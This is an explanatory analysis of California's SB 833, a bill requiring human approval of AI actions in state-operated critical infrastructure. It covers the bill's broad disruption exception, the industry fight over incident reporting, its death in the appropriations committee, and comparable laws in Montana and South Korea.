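California's Senate Bill 833 would have required a person to approve a system's actions in advance, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets a high-risk system act without approval if people can stop it. The bill is probably the most direct attempt so far to legally require a human in the loop for infrastructure. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2025. Nobody voted against it in the Senate or in the Assembly committee that examined its content, but it died in August 2026 in the committee that reviews what bills cost.

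### What the bill required

The bill applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. The last version of the text, reproduced with earlier ones in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), covers sectors from dams, energy and water to financial services. The bill did not apply to private companies or cities, so it would not have covered the document search tool at Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, although Senate staff discussed that tool in their analysis. It probably would not have covered California's grid operator either, because the operator is a nonprofit corporation.

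The last version, from July 2025, required an agency to ensure that a person monitored the AI in real time and approved "any plan or action" before the AI carried it out. If prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would review the system's actions periodically instead. Agencies had until 1 July 2026 to set up this oversight.

Each agency also had to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel", with these duties:

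- set up and run the oversight arrangements
- take annual training in AI safety and risk management, which the state's Department of Technology would develop
- assess each system every year for compliance, performance and risks, including any that could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 of property damage
- identify any changes the oversight arrangements need
- send the department a summary of the findings.

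The bill let any "human" approve an action. The designated employee managed the oversight arrangements, but the training covered AI rather than dams or power lines, so an agency could have let someone with no experience of reservoirs approve a release of water. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the bill also didn't require that the person monitoring the system be able to stop it.

### A reservoir and a set of traffic lights

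Suppose a state agency runs a reservoir with room for another 60 million cubic metres of water when a storm arrives. Each morning an AI program proposes a release rate for the next 24 hours. Water is flowing in at 500 cubic metres a second, and the program should propose releasing 300, but a misplaced decimal point makes it propose 30.

At that rate the reservoir fills in about 35 hours. A reviewer who spends an hour checking the plan against the weather forecast and the previous day's release uses less than 3% of that time. If the reviewer misses the error, the next morning's review still comes 11 hours before the reservoir is full. Approval hardly disrupts anything here, so the exception should not apply.

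Traffic signals are much faster. Caltrans, the state's transport department, uses AI on some pilot corridors to adjust signal timing to the traffic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). If such a system sets new timings at 20 junctions every 90 seconds, it makes 800 decisions an hour. Spending 10 seconds checking each one would take more than two hours of work every hour. At least three people would have to be on duty at all times just to check the decisions, and new timings would often be delayed until someone approved them.

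Periodic review seems right for the traffic signals, because bad timing mostly causes queues, and signal cabinets normally contain a separate device that sets the lights flashing if conflicting directions get a green light at once. But the bill did not make the exception depend on any such protection.

### How far the exception reached

Before July 2025, the bill's exception was narrower. The exception covered only existing automated decision systems, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. But it removed the duties both to monitor such a system and to approve its actions. The July version kept real-time monitoring for every system and made the approval requirement much easier to drop.

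The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defended the change at a hearing on 16 July 2025. She argued that 911 would "fall apart" if a person had to decide every time the emergency line used an automated system, so agencies should decide for themselves how to keep a human in the loop (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The example is a good one, because a caller with a medical emergency may not have time to wait for an approval.

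However, the bill's exception covered much more than emergencies. It applied if approval disrupted the AI system, whereas the timing condition for the solvent tank depends on whether a person can respond before harm occurs. An agency might have called approval disruptive only because it had too few staff to review the requests.

The exception also applied to a whole system rather than to particular actions. Suppose the reservoir program also moves the gates every five minutes to keep the release at the approved rate. Having a person approve all 288 movements a day would be disruptive. On a literal reading, the agency could then have put the entire program under periodic review, even though a person could easily approve the daily release plan.

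The agency's own oversight personnel would have decided whether approval was too disruptive and assessed each year whether the agency complied. Nobody outside the agency had to agree, and the bill set no minimum frequency for periodic reviews. An earlier state survey suggests that such self-assessment can be lenient. All 198 state bodies that replied reported having no "high-risk" automated decision systems, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in infrastructure. The survey is only indirect evidence, because it used a different definition, concerned mainly with decisions about matters such as housing and credit.

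The exception probably would have exempted most control applications, because having to wait for approval disrupts nearly any software designed to act by itself. The rule was most likely to apply to software that already proposes an action and waits, where it would have changed little. It might still have mattered when an agency wanted to move from AI advice to direct control, as Google did with its cooling systems. Someone would have had to decide that approval was too disruptive, and could later have had to defend that decision.

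A better exception would cover only actions that are too minor to need approval, or where waiting for approval could cause harm. In return, the agency would have to set fixed limits on what the AI may do and give the person watching a way to stop it.

### Incident reporting and the industry's objections

Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, supported the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that a single accident could cost the state far more than the oversight, and that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure. At the July hearing, Jai Jaisimha of Transparency Coalition.ai warned that the generative AI the grid operator planned to use in managing outages could hallucinate. The concern is reasonable, but the tool reads outage notices and does not switch lines, and the bill probably did not apply to its owner.

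Technology and business groups, led by the trade association TechNet, mainly opposed a part of the bill that McNerney had added only that month. It required reports of "AI adverse events" in critical infrastructure, from private companies as well as state agencies:

| Type of event | Deadline after detection |
|---|---|
| Ongoing urgent threat to public health or safety | 4 hours |
| Death or serious injury | 24 hours |
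| Significant disruption or compromised data | 72 hours |
| Any other adverse event | 14 days |

TechNet objected that the reports would contain trade secrets and could attract hackers, and that the state could publish information about an event before anyone had established the facts. It also argued that tight deadlines would divert people from fixing the problem, and that companies could be liable for events they only "should have known" about. Some of this criticism was fair. The definition of an adverse event included any system failure that required manual intervention to restore service, which could have covered many routine operator takeovers.

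The drafting was also too lenient in places. The reporting deadlines ran from the first business day on which the operator knew of the event, so the four-hour deadline for an urgent threat on a Saturday apparently would not have started to run until Monday. The penalty for failing to report was at most $500 for every seven days, which would do little to deter a large company.

McNerney agreed to remove the reporting rules, partly to avoid a conflict with another bill. That was probably SB 53, which became law in 2025 and requires large AI developers to report safety incidents to the state. Because SB 53 applies to developers, it does not require a state agency to report that its AI opened the wrong gate. Each report under SB 833 would also have described how well human oversight had worked in the incident. Without these reports, the state lost a way to learn whether approval prevents accidents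 in practice, which seems a lot to give up to end the dispute.

After the removal, TechNet softened its position to "opposed unless amended" and asked lawmakers to limit the bill to high-risk systems. Bauer-Kahan asked whether critical infrastructure isn't always high-risk, and TechNet's representative had no ready answer. One answer is that the risk depends on the action as well as the sector. A program that schedules the repainting of a bridge helps to manage critical infrastructure, but a mistake in the schedule is unlikely to hurt anyone. A bill limited to critical actions would have required fewer approvals and perhaps a smaller exception.

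### How the bill failed

The official record, as reproduced by CalMatters and in LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), shows no votes against the bill in any of the three committees that passed it or on the Senate floor before it reached the Assembly's budget reviewers:

| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | Passed, 12 to 0 |
| 23 May 2025 | Senate Appropriations Committee | Passed, 6 to 0 |
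| 3 June 2025 | Full Senate | Passed, 37 to 0 |
| 16 July 2025 | Assembly privacy committee | Passed, 15 to 0 |
| 20 August 2025 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Placed on the suspense file |
| 29 August 2025 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Hearing postponed |
| 13 August 2026 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Held in committee |

The suspense file holds bills awaiting a joint review of their effect on the state budget. Bills generally go there if they would cost the state $150,000 or more (Szigeti, 2026, *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action*). SB 833 far exceeded that threshold. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833* (2025) puts the Department of Technology's costs at $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year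 afterwards, mostly on six new positions and monitoring software. The total across all agencies might have reached tens of millions of dollars a year.

Whether that is too much depends on how many accidents approval would prevent. If the law cost $20 million a year and a serious accident would cost $1 billion, the law would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such an accident by two percentage points. Approval seems unlikely to reduce the risk that much if reviewers catch as few bad requests as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

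The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records SB 833's outcome as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. Cost is the most likely explanation, since the committee advanced two other McNerney bills on AI and automated decisions the same day. The hearing was the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended on 31 August. The California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* calls the bills that did not advance "effectively dead". SB 833 therefore did not become law, and reviving it would require a new bill.

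### A stricter bill for utilities

While SB 833 was stalled, McNerney tried again with SB 1011, introduced in February 2026 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The bill applied to electricity and gas utilities, including private ones. Its first version required a person to approve every output of a high-risk automated decision system, with no exception for cases where approval would be disruptive.

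The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) warns that requiring approval before action could have stopped utilities from using automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault has passed. The rule could also have affected valves that shut off gas automatically in an earthquake. An association of city-owned utilities called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems. So SB 833 needed an exception, but the one it included was too broad.

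Senators then rewrote SB 1011 so that the state's utilities regulator would set the rules for human approval by 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), an intermediate version required reviewers to have expertise in the work, enough time and information, and the authority to refuse without being penalized. It also barred workflows and performance targets that made refusal impractical. These conditions address much of what went wrong at Buncefield and in the experiments on approval, and SB 833 had nothing comparable. Senators deleted the conditions in May 2026 and left a more general requirement for enough staff to make review meaningful.

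SB 1011 also divided lawmakers more than SB 833 had. The California Senate's *SB 1011* (2026) lists committee votes of 13 to 3, 7 to 2 and 5 to 2. Trade unions sponsored the bill, and its protections for utility workers' jobs may explain some of the opposition. On 28 May, McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

### Laws in Montana and South Korea

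Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* describes SB 833 as potentially "the first such law in the nation". Montana had already enacted the Right to Compute Act that spring, which covers AI in critical infrastructure but does not require human approval. The act is mainly meant to limit government restrictions on the private use of computers. When an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the act requires the organisation that deploys the system to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

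The Montana law covers private companies, which SB 833 did not, but requires much less of them. A company may write the policy after it has deployed the system, and the policy need not give anyone the authority to approve or stop an action. A dam owner could comply by writing a sensible policy and still let the AI operate the gates without human control.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does require human involvement in "high-impact" AI. This category includes systems that could significantly affect people's lives or safety in energy supply, drinking water production or nuclear facilities. Under Article 34, businesses that provide such AI, or products and services that use it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also have a risk management plan and keep records of their safety measures.

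The article does not specify whether supervision means approving each action or monitoring the system and intervening, so the supplier of an AI that doses chemicals at a Korean waterworks could probably comply by having a person monitor it and intervene when needed. At a state-run plant in California, SB 833 would have required human approval before the AI acted, unless the agency found this too disruptive.
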